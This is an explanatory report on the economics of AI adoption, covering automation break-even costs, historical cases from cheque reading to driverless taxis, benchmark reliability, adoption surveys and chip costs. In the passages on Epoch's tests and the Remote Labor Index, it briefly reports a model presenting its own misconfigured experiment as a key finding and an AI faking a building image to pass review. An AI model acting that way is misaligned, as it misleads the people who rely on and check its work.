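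Svanberg and colleagues searched a US government database of about 1,000 occupations and found 420 tasks that depend on looking at something, such as inspecting products for damage or examining medical images. In an online survey, people familiar with each job estimated how accurate a worker has to be. The researchers then worked out how much data a system would need to be that accurate, and added the cost of the data to the cost of computing, engineering and upkeep over a five-year life. They counted a task as worth automating at a given firm if this total was less than the pay of the workers who did it. Because they assumed the system was as accurate as the worker, the cost of errors was the same for both and didn't affect the comparison.

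Using a case study of one project, Svanberg and colleagues assumed that the engineering for an AI system would cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. At their discount rate of 5%, this comes to about $2.9 million over five years. Even with free data and computing, a firm would have to spend about $630,000 a year on staff for the task before automation could break even. In their example of a small bakery, five bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients, which costs the bakery only $14,000 a year.

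About 36% of jobs in American businesses included at least one vision task, but only 8% included one worth automating. The tasks worth automating made up 23% of pay for vision tasks, or 0.4% of all pay. Changing any one cost assumption raised that 23% share to at most 33%. In a "bare-bones" case with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, it reached 49%. The remaining work was spread too thinly across firms to justify even a small engineering team.

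These numbers are based on each firm adapting its own network to each task, at cloud prices from April 2023. A firm can now send a photograph to an already trained general-purpose model, which looks closer to the bare-bones case, so the 23% is out of date. The point about scattered work is less dated, since someone still has to install the camera in the bakery and decide what happens when the system flags a bad egg. In a summary for Brookings, *The last mile problem in AI*, some of the same researchers expect automation to come in two phases. Firms first automate the tasks where it is already profitable, and then the pace slows because the remaining tasks require cheaper AI or new business models.

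*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) drops the earlier assumption that a firm automates a task completely or not at all. In its model, a firm chooses how accurate a system to pay for and leaves the remaining work to people. Good accuracy is fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more, so partial automation is often cheapest. About 11% of pay for vision tasks was worth automating at the level of single firms, and most of the saving came from partial automation. The earlier model's figure was 23%, but the two models differ too much to conclude that automation became less attractive. If many firms share one system, the fixed cost per firm falls, and the share of pay worth automating rises sharply.

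Li and colleagues think partial automation will often be the long-run outcome, and they expect the same of language models. Their prediction for language models seems less certain, because they assume that a firm pays for the training that adds the last few points of accuracy on its own task. If the next general-purpose model is more accurate at everything, the firm gets those points without paying for the training.

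Progress on text-based work seems to be broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), workers made more than 17,000 evaluations of AI's performance on over 3,000 tasks from their own occupations. Quality was high and improving quickly across a wide range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps limited to a few of them. Better quality means fewer errors, but running costs can still matter. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues note that many tasks are already not worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale.

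### Cheques and card fraud

Banks once paid staff to type in the amount on every cheque. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a neural network that took over much of this work. American banks began using it in June 1996, and it was soon reading millions of cheques a day. A cheque-reading system was economically viable if it could read half the cheques with less than 1% errors and send the rest to human operators.

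On a test of 646 business cheques, the network read 82% correctly, passed 17% to people and misread 1%. An earlier system had passed on 31% at the same error rate. The gain therefore came from leaving staff with about half as many cheques to type. A system that can flag its likely errors needs people only for the doubtful cases, which is much cheaper than having them check everything.

In 1992 HNC Software introduced Falcon, which used a neural network to score card payments for signs of fraud. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection with a Neural-Network*, Ghosh and Reilly (1994) tested such a network on two months of account activity at a card issuer. It caught about ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the existing rules, with a twentieth of the false alarms, and Mellon Bank installed the system.

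No bank could pay people to examine every payment, so fraud detection suited software from the start. Individual errors also did little harm, since a false alarm meant a phone call to the customer and a missed fraud usually cost a limited sum. The fall in false alarms mainly reduced the cost of checking, because staff had to investigate each one. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, so banks and merchants bore most of the losses, and a bank that bought better software kept much of the saving.

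### Upkeep and expert systems

An expert system applies rules that programmers write after interviewing specialists. XCON, which John McDermott developed at Carnegie Mellon University, checked orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and worked out which parts each machine needed. When people did this work, customers often received machines with missing parts, which Digital had to supply for free. Digital began using XCON in 1980. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy, and by one estimate it saved the company $25 million a year.

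XCON was worthwhile for Digital because it prevented errors, but the upkeep limited how far other firms could copy it. The system started with under a thousand rules and had more than 10,000 by the end of the 1980s. New products kept making old rules wrong, so Digital's engineers had to change around 40% of the rules every year. Digital sold enough computers to spread this cost over many orders. A firm with a few hundred orders a year would have faced much the same kind of work for a small fraction of the saving.

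Whether an application stays in use also depends on factors that a break-even calculation leaves out, such as whether users accept it. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?*, followed up the first wave of commercial expert systems and found that about a third were still thriving in 1992. Most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, but generally not because they had missed their technical or economic goals. Users had not accepted them, the developers had left, or the company's priorities had changed. Losing developers is partly a cost problem, since a system that only its departed developer understands is very expensive to maintain.

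### Translation at different stakes

In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, known as ALPAC, judged machine translation slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation. Much of the expense was paying people to correct the output before anyone could use it. The US government then ended most of its funding for machine translation.

Canada began using the technique 11 years later, in 1977, when a system called METEO started translating public weather forecasts from English into French. It eventually handled about 30 million words a year. Forecasts use a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns, so the system made few errors and human translators could correct them quickly. Restricting the task lowered the error rate long before the general problem was solved, as it did for speech recognition in telephone menus.

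For someone who wants the gist of a foreign web page, free online translation needs only to be better than no translation, which is usually the alternative. By 2016 Google Translate was handling more than 100 billion words a day. Even at ten cents a word, human translators would have charged $10 billion a day for this, so most of the text would never have been sent to them.

Errors do far more harm in a consent form for surgery, where the law may require human review. A 2024 US regulation requires health programmes that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical texts. A hospital under this rule must pay for the review even if it believes the software makes fewer mistakes than its translators.

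### Driverless taxis and rare, costly errors

A driverless taxi saves more in drivers' wages with each mile, but it also has a small chance of killing someone. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. Deaths this rare make the error rate hard to measure, and the cost of a death is also hard to estimate. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

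Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened rides without a safety driver to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and by April 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and estimated that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

Cruise, owned by General Motors, lost its driverless permits in California over one accident. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Three weeks later, the state suspended the permits, citing the accident and accusing Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

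Regulation and trust decided Cruise's outcome more than its average accident rate did. When an error makes a regulator close the whole business, the company also loses the revenue from all its future trips, and the average accident rate doesn't include that loss. Cruise's running costs were a problem even without the accident. According to *The New York Times*, it employed about 1.5 operations staff per vehicle in 2023, so replacing the driver had not yet saved any labour.

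### Who checks the work: code and mammograms

The coding assistant GitHub Copilot went on general sale in June 2022 for $10 a month. A programmer who costs $60 an hour recovers that price by saving ten minutes a month, and there is almost nothing to install. Code is also unusually easy to check, because tests catch many errors before they reach a customer. Since the price is so low, whether Copilot is worth using depends mainly on how long programmers spend reading and correcting its output.

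The time spent reviewing and correcting AI output can cancel the time it saves. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks. The 16 developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to today's assistants. The developers' misjudgement still matters because many firms rely on staff impressions to decide whether a tool is worth using.

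Tests also miss some errors, including security flaws, which are the hardest to notice and often the most expensive. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that a leading coding agent passed functional tests on 64.8% of tasks but security tests on only 36.9%. Endor Labs sells security tools, so it has an interest in the result. The agent was 72% cheaper than the preceding version, and its median time per task fell from 7.2 minutes to 1.9, but it was no better on security.

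Errors in breast cancer screening can do serious harm, and skilled people already check each other's work. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that compared this practice with AI-supported screening in about 106,000 women. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each mammogram, except those with the highest risk scores, which two radiologists read.

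Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results showed that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. Because AI reduced both labour and missed cancers, it is worth using whatever value one puts on a missed cancer, unless the software costs more than the radiologists' time it saves. The benefit to patients is less certain than the gain in detection. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

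In the trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram, so a doctor remained responsible for every decision. Removing that radiologist would raise liability questions that better accuracy alone cannot resolve.

Payment rules can also spread a tool that isn't worth using. American regulators approved an earlier kind of detection software for mammograms in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older people, began paying extra for its use. By 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared more than 600,000 mammograms and found that radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. Clinics still gained from using it because the insurer paid for it.

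### Why test scores predict use poorly

To apply the break-even rule, a firm needs the error rate on its own tasks, the cost of those errors and the cost of finding them. A benchmark score gives an average error rate on someone else's tasks, and two systems with the same average can be worth very different amounts. If a system always fails on the same 3% of cases, the firm can learn to send those cases to a person, but if the failures are random, someone has to check everything.

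*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of inconsistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Across all 18 models, the gap between a model's best performance and its reliable performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

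Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once and the failure looked absurd. This selected for the models' weak spots, so the figures don't estimate error rates in an office. Still, the results show that a correct answer in a trial is weak evidence that the model will answer a similar question correctly later. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text, so a firm that works with photographs or scanned forms faces a greater risk of errors than one that works with plain documents.

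Real work involves difficulties that many tests remove. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes one set of tasks that reviewers checked for complete instructions and materials. Employees often have to find the materials themselves and work out what the instructions mean. Tests can also add difficulties that ordinary work lacks. The tasks in another benchmark, APEX-Agents, were made harder using language models, and it is unclear how much less like ordinary work this made them.

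In a more direct test in October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standard they apply to employees, where 100% means that Epoch would be content to hand the task over to the model. The two leading models averaged 65%.

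*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that a score of 65% is still a failed task, because a manager would have rejected or revised every one of the results. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test. A reader who trusted the write-up would have drawn a false conclusion. Finding the mistake required someone who understood the experiment, which makes errors like this expensive to check for. By contrast, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because a model could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step.

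The next round, in November, shows that average benchmark scores may be a poor guide to performance on a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The tasks are a narrow sample from one small research organisation, but the 17-point gap would matter to any employer choosing between the two on their index scores.

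Models also preferred their own output to better human work in these tests, which makes it harder to save money by having AI check the work. Automated checking was also unreliable on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects. Its human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model's acceptance rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months. An automated judge tuned on earlier models ranked the newer ones in roughly the right order but overstated two models' acceptance rates by a factor of two to three. In one case, the AI had used an image generator to fake a picture of a building design, and a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D file.

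The best model had a budget of up to $150 per project. If every project used the full budget, each acceptable result would cost about $950 in computing, and the client would still have to pay someone to find it among five or so failures.

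## How widely AI is used, and for which tasks

Surveys of AI use in the United States give very different totals, which can all be right because they count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three results from late 2025: about 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used it in their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked for a firm that had adopted it.

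### Surveys and company records

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of employers whether they have used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it within six months. Firms' predictions have become more accurate. TechInformed, a trade news site, describes a government working paper that compared them with later use. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, slightly more than a fifth of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and about 21% were.

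In November 2025 the Bureau broadened its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. A bakery that uses a chatbot only for advertising now counts. Dror Poleg, a writer who charts the series, warns that the jump in the figures at that point is not all growth. Allen found that the share had already risen by 68% in the year to September 2025 under the old question.

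The main American survey of workers' AI use is the Real-Time Population Survey, which Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* Each quarter, about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 complete it online for a small payment. They come from a commercial panel rather than a random sample, but the results closely match official surveys on working hours, earnings and working from home. Those with a job answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and a similar one about use outside work.

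Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product during the quarter. The company starts with anonymised data from its own software, then adjusts for population, internet access, and other firms' devices and operating systems.

| Who is counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% |
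| US firms that used AI, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US workers who use generative AI for their job | November 2025 | 41% |
| US labour force at firms that have adopted AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| US adults under 65 who use generative AI outside work | April to June 2026 | 54.8% |
| US working-age people, from Microsoft's records | January to March 2026 | 31.3% |
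| World's working-age people, from Microsoft's records | January to March 2026 | 17.8% |

The first row comes from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The figure for use outside work comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (2026).

### Why the counts differ so much

Most firms are small, and large firms use AI more, so the share of workers at firms that use AI is higher than the share of firms that use it. Suppose one firm with 900 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each do not. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of workers are at a firm that does. When Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighted firms in the Census data by number of employees, the share using AI rose from 18% to 32%.

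The 78% figure comes from a survey of senior leaders and counts every employee of an adopting firm, even those who never use the software. The worker survey counts only people who use AI themselves, but it also captures use that the employer doesn't know about. If an accountant edits an email with a free chatbot, whoever fills in the Census form may not know, or may not think it worth reporting. According to TechInformed, the Federal Reserve also says some respondents may give the answer they think looks good.

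The two American figures for people in general are harder to reconcile, but the higher one, from an online panel, is probably closer to the truth. Such a panel may attract people who like new technology, but its results for ChatGPT match those of a survey that recruits people by postal address and includes some without internet access. Microsoft's lower figure depends on inferring what happens on devices it can't observe. Its figures are more useful for comparing countries, which vary widely, with the United Arab Emirates first at 70.1% and the United States 21st.

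None of these figures separates people who rely on AI from occasional users, so the share of working hours in which people use it gives a better idea of reliance. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) estimated that workers used generative AI during 5.7% of all working hours in August 2025, up from 4.1% the previous November. By the second quarter of 2026, nearly four in ten employed adults had used it for work in the past week, but Poleg notes that the share of hours was still rising slowly.

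### Writing, advice, looking things up and code

Companies that run chatbots can see what people use them for. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) draws on a sample of ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It covers accounts that individuals manage and leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it probably understates business and technical use.

*What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that in a 2025 study by OpenAI and outside economists, practical guidance made up 28.3% of conversations, writing 28.1%, looking for information 21.3% and computer programming only about 4%. Writing was the most common use at work, but 73% of use was unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*. In early 2026, the fastest-growing work tasks were content creation, health-related documentation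 and information retrieval, according to OpenAI (2026).

Claude's users do much more coding. Anthropic (2026) sampled a million consumer conversations from November 2025, and a million requests from the same month from businesses that had built Claude into their own software. The ten most common tasks made up nearly a quarter of the conversations and almost a third of the business requests, and much of this was writing and changing code, iAfrica reports. In its June 2026 edition, Anthropic added Cowork, its agent for office tasks, and began to classify what each conversation produced.

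The general public uses AI most for advice and writing, in roughly equal measure, then for looking things up, and far less for code. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time of the study, so its ranking describes far more people than Claude's. The ChatGPT ranking may still understate how much work AI does on code, because a coding agent can work for hours on a single message.

Chat records are a poor guide to which occupations use AI. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fall under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations that officially include this task. If a lawyer asks for help wording a contract, software that classifies the conversation by its text alone will probably label it as editing rather than legal work.

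Bick and colleagues therefore asked workers directly. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones involved generative AI. Use was highest for analysing data, interpreting information and writing, and lowest for manual work and work directly with people or equipment. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but no task had a usage rate above 70%.

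Researchers have published "exposure scores", which predict how much AI could affect each task. Depending on the score, these explain between 7% and 44% of the variation in actual use across tasks. Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than the scores predict. Bick and colleagues suggest that modest technical skills, or privacy and compliance rules, may limit these workers' use. People with a lot of freedom in how they work tend to use AI more than predicted.

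Only 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations in the 2025 study concerned relationships, feelings or personal reflections, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*, although other researchers had called therapy a core use of chatbots. Because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, that share is still a very large number of conversations.

### Comparison with personal computers and the internet

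People have adopted generative AI faster than they did personal computers or the internet. Bick, Blandin and Deming measure adoption from the first mass-market version of each technology. Three years after IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, 19.7% of American adults used a personal computer. Three years after the internet opened to commercial traffic in 1995, 30.1% used it. Nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, 54.6% used generative AI.

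This comparison favours AI because a personal computer cost thousands of dollars, while ChatGPT was free and ran on computers and phones that people already owned. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about cost in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, and add that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend using each technology. The starting dates are also debatable, since hobbyists were buying home computers in the 1970s.

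Bick, Blandin and Deming found that generative AI has spread at work about as fast as the personal computer did. That is not especially fast, given how much less it costs to start using a chatbot. Generative AI's overall adoption has been faster than that of earlier technologies mostly because of personal use.

### Two cases where supply ran ahead of use

The music streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which on peak days is more than half of all uploads. But Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that these tracks account for only 1 to 3% of streams, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudsters upload tracks and play them automatically to collect royalties. If 85% are still fraudulent, real listening to AI music makes up less than half a percent of all streams.

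Poor sound quality is unlikely to explain why AI songs make up a smaller share of streams than of new uploads. In a blind test with two AI songs and one human song, 97% of people could not tell which was which. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, which explains some of the gap. Even without this policy, a large share of new uploads would not turn into a large share of streams, because new songs by unknown human musicians also get few listeners.

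In a survey published in November, Deezer (2026) found that 74% of streaming users believed they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. The company's internal data showed that 57% of users had at least one such track. A headline about AI music could therefore truthfully give a figure of over 50% or under 3%, depending on what it measures.

Students in one trial made little use of an AI tutor, even though their schools had removed most of the usual obstacles. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the two-year randomised trial, which took place in 18 Tennessee middle schools. During daily remedial maths sessions, some grades used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, while the others kept their usual lessons. Khanmigo gives hints and guiding questions but withholds answers. It was free for students, and a teacher was in the room.

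Almost all students (96%) tried the tutor, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what Khan Academy achieves without AI.

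The programme may still be good value at roughly $15 per student per year, since intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. But if these students had been asked in a survey whether they had used an AI tutor, 96% would have said yes. Khan Academy has since redesigned the site so that Khanmigo starts automatically during practice, which should help show whether students didn't want help or just didn't think to ask for it.

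### The delay between adoption and productivity

The electric motor is the standard example of a useful technology that took decades to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David described this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half by 1920, and manufacturing productivity grew quickly over the next decade.

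In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Owners with a working steam plant had little reason to rebuild before it wore out.

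Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a related effect called the productivity J-curve. When a firm adopts a major new technology, it has to spend time on training and new procedures. Official statistics count that time as a cost, but mostly don't count the new procedures as output.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year, and it assigns ten of them to reorganise the work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10%, even though those ten workers are producing something valuable. When they finish, all 100 workers return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity jumps, but the statistics overstate the improvement because they leave out the earlier investment that made it possible. A graph of measured productivity dips and then rises, like the letter J.

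Light use explains much of why AI's effect on American productivity is hard to see, though the J-curve may also contribute. In the August 2025 survey, workers reported that generative AI saved them time equal to 1.6% of all working hours. Even if firms had turned every saved hour into extra output, productivity would have risen by only about 1.6% in the nearly three years since ChatGPT's release. People also misjudge the time they save. The programmers in the 2025 trial described earlier believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent rise in American productivity growth mainly to causes that predate generative AI.

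Disappointing productivity figures are weak evidence for the J-curve, because they could appear whether or not a boom is coming. Better evidence would be heavy spending on training and reorganisation, followed by faster productivity growth at the firms that spent the most.

Total output is also hard to interpret, because building data centres raises it. In November 2026, Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate this effect at 0.3% of GDP, or 0.6% including the effect of higher share prices. By the third quarter, investment in data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, which don't add to American output. The estimate deliberately leaves out any productivity gains from AI, so it would be the same even if nobody had found a use for the data centres.

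### The dispute over what sets the pace

Kapoor and colleagues think people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They think such delays could be shortened, and want researchers to work out how to make testing faster. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks, so today's benchmark results may exaggerate how much work people can already hand over to AI.

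Others blame the slow spread on what AI still can't do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that an AI as capable as a human employee would spread very quickly. Firms hire people all the time, even though new employees take months to learn the job and may turn out to be bad choices. An AI worker could read all of a firm's documents in minutes, and the firm could copy one that had proved itself. If Patel is right, the electric motor is a poor comparison, because a system that can do a whole job would fit into the existing organisation without the kind of rebuilding that factories needed for the motor.

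Driverless taxis are a partial test, because they replace the driver completely. In spring 2025, more than four years after opening to the public, Waymo still operated in only a few American cities. This slow expansion supports Kapoor and colleagues' view, although a taxi company also has to buy cars and map streets, which software that does a worker's job would not require.

*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) sets out points of agreement between people who expect superintelligence within years and people who see AI as a normal technology. Both groups expected AI to behave mostly like a normal technology until a much stronger kind of general AI appears, if one does. They also expected AI to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029, because it handles unusual cases badly. Slow adoption of today's tools doesn't settle their disagreement,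 because both groups expect it.

Kapoor and colleagues get some support from the fact that people who do nearly the same work, with access to much the same AI models, differ in whether they use them. The models' abilities therefore can't be the whole explanation. Bick and colleagues found that workers who use AI for one task are more likely to use it for others. They suggest that people make a one-time effort to learn how to use it and then keep finding new uses. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of tasks, over time. An AI that could do a whole job might not depend on this learning, since the worker would no longer have to operate it.

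The most useful evidence on what slows adoption would come from work that AI can do reliably from start to finish. If firms start using AI for that work within months, the main obstacle was probably missing capabilities, whereas a delay of years would probably mean it was obstacles within organisations. Comparing jobs that AI does equally well but that have different rules, such as bookkeeping and medical diagnosis, would also help. So would seeing whether new firms built around AI take customers from older firms with the same tools.

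Online freelance work would be an especially good test of Patel's argument, because clients already buy finished files from strangers and would have little to reorganise if they switched to AI. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, the best AI's work was acceptable only 15.8% of the time, which helps explain why clients still hire people. If that figure reached 90% and clients kept paying human freelancers for years, that would be strong evidence against Patel's argument.

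## How cheaper chips widen use, and how use pays for more chips

In 2013 Google projected that it would have to double its data centres if people spent three minutes a day on voice search using its new neural-network speech recogniser. The recogniser was already good enough to use, but running it for that many people on ordinary processors would have been very expensive.

### A chip for voice search

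Google had discussed buying or building special chips since 2006 but had always decided against it, because few of its programs could use them and those few could run almost for free on spare capacity in its data centres. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes how the voice search projection led Google to buy GPUs for training and start a rush project to make its own chip for inference, with a goal of ten times the cost-performance of a GPU. Engineers designed, built and deployed the chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in 15 months.

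Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying inputs by the network's adjustable numbers, or weights, and adding up the products. The TPU does this on a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, 65,536 in all, each of which holds one weight. Inputs flow across the grid from one side. Each multiplier multiplies the input by its weight, adds the product to a running total and passes the total to the next multiplier. The chip can therefore read an input from memory once and use it 256 times, which saves a lot of energy because reading from a large memory uses much more energy than arithmetic. The grid takes 700 million steps a second, and each multiplier does one multiplication and one addition per step, so the chip can perform about 92 trillion operations per second.

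So many multipliers fit on one chip because each works at low precision. Training usually needs numbers with a fractional part, but a finished network works nearly as well after engineers round its weights to 8-bit whole numbers, which can take only 256 values. Multiplying 8-bit whole numbers can use a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying 16-bit numbers with fractional parts.

The chip also had to respond quickly, because people use slow services less. The developers of one of Google's main networks wanted 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. This limit leaves much of an ordinary chip's capacity unused. Chips process requests most efficiently in large batches, because they load the weights once per batch, but large batches take longer to finish. At close to 7 milliseconds, an Intel processor handled 5,482 requests per second and an Nvidia GPU handled 13,461, or 37% of the GPU's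 maximum without a time limit. The TPU handled 225,000, or 80% of its maximum.

Jouppi and colleagues tested six networks that represented 95% of the TPU's work. On average, weighted by use, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the Intel processor and 15 times as fast as the GPU, both from the same period. Its speedup over the Intel processor ranged from 1.2 to 71 times. The speedup was smallest for two recurrent networks, which handle sequences such as sentences, because the TPU spent most of its time on them waiting for weights to arrive from memory. With the GPU's faster memory, the TPU would have been about three times as fast as it was, on average.

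The comparison with the Intel processor somewhat favors the TPU, since the processor was doing more precise arithmetic. Google's engineers had tried 8-bit arithmetic on the processor for only one network, which then ran about 3.5 times faster. Google kept its chip prices secret, so the researchers used work done per watt as a stand-in for cost. Whole servers with TPUs did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as servers with GPUs, which suggests that Google met its tenfold goal.

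One application had justified the expense of the TPU, but others soon benefited from its cheap inference. By 2016 Google was also using it for search ranking, translation, image recognition and the Go program AlphaGo. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022) credits the chips with dramatic improvements in Google's speech recognition, translation and image classification, presumably because Google could now afford to run larger networks.

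### What a dollar of chips buys

Chip price-performance has kept improving, though unevenly. Epoch AI measured a gain of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (plausible range 36 to 66%), equivalent to doubling every 1.7 years. Average performance per dollar spent rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then about doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Chips have become more expensive, but each dollar spent on them buys more calculation. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but it performs about 200 times as much calculation, or 37 times as much per dollar.

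Some of the differences in performance per dollar between chips come from profit margins rather than engineering. A recent TPU, the v6e, offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. But Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the GB300's price includes Nvidia's high margin. Only companies that need enough chips to justify designing their own can avoid that margin.

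Better chips also don't guarantee lower rental prices. Many AI companies rent GPUs by the hour, and the price of an H100 on a one-year rental rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* reported $2.74 an hour for actual transactions and a median advertised rate of $3.53. These measures aren't strictly comparable, but the H100 clearly became more expensive to rent as it aged, even while newer chips offered more performance per dollar of purchase price.

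### The price of a fixed level of capability

Customers of language models mostly pay per token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. These figures understate the improvement for users, because an economy model in 2026 can do far more than one in 2020.

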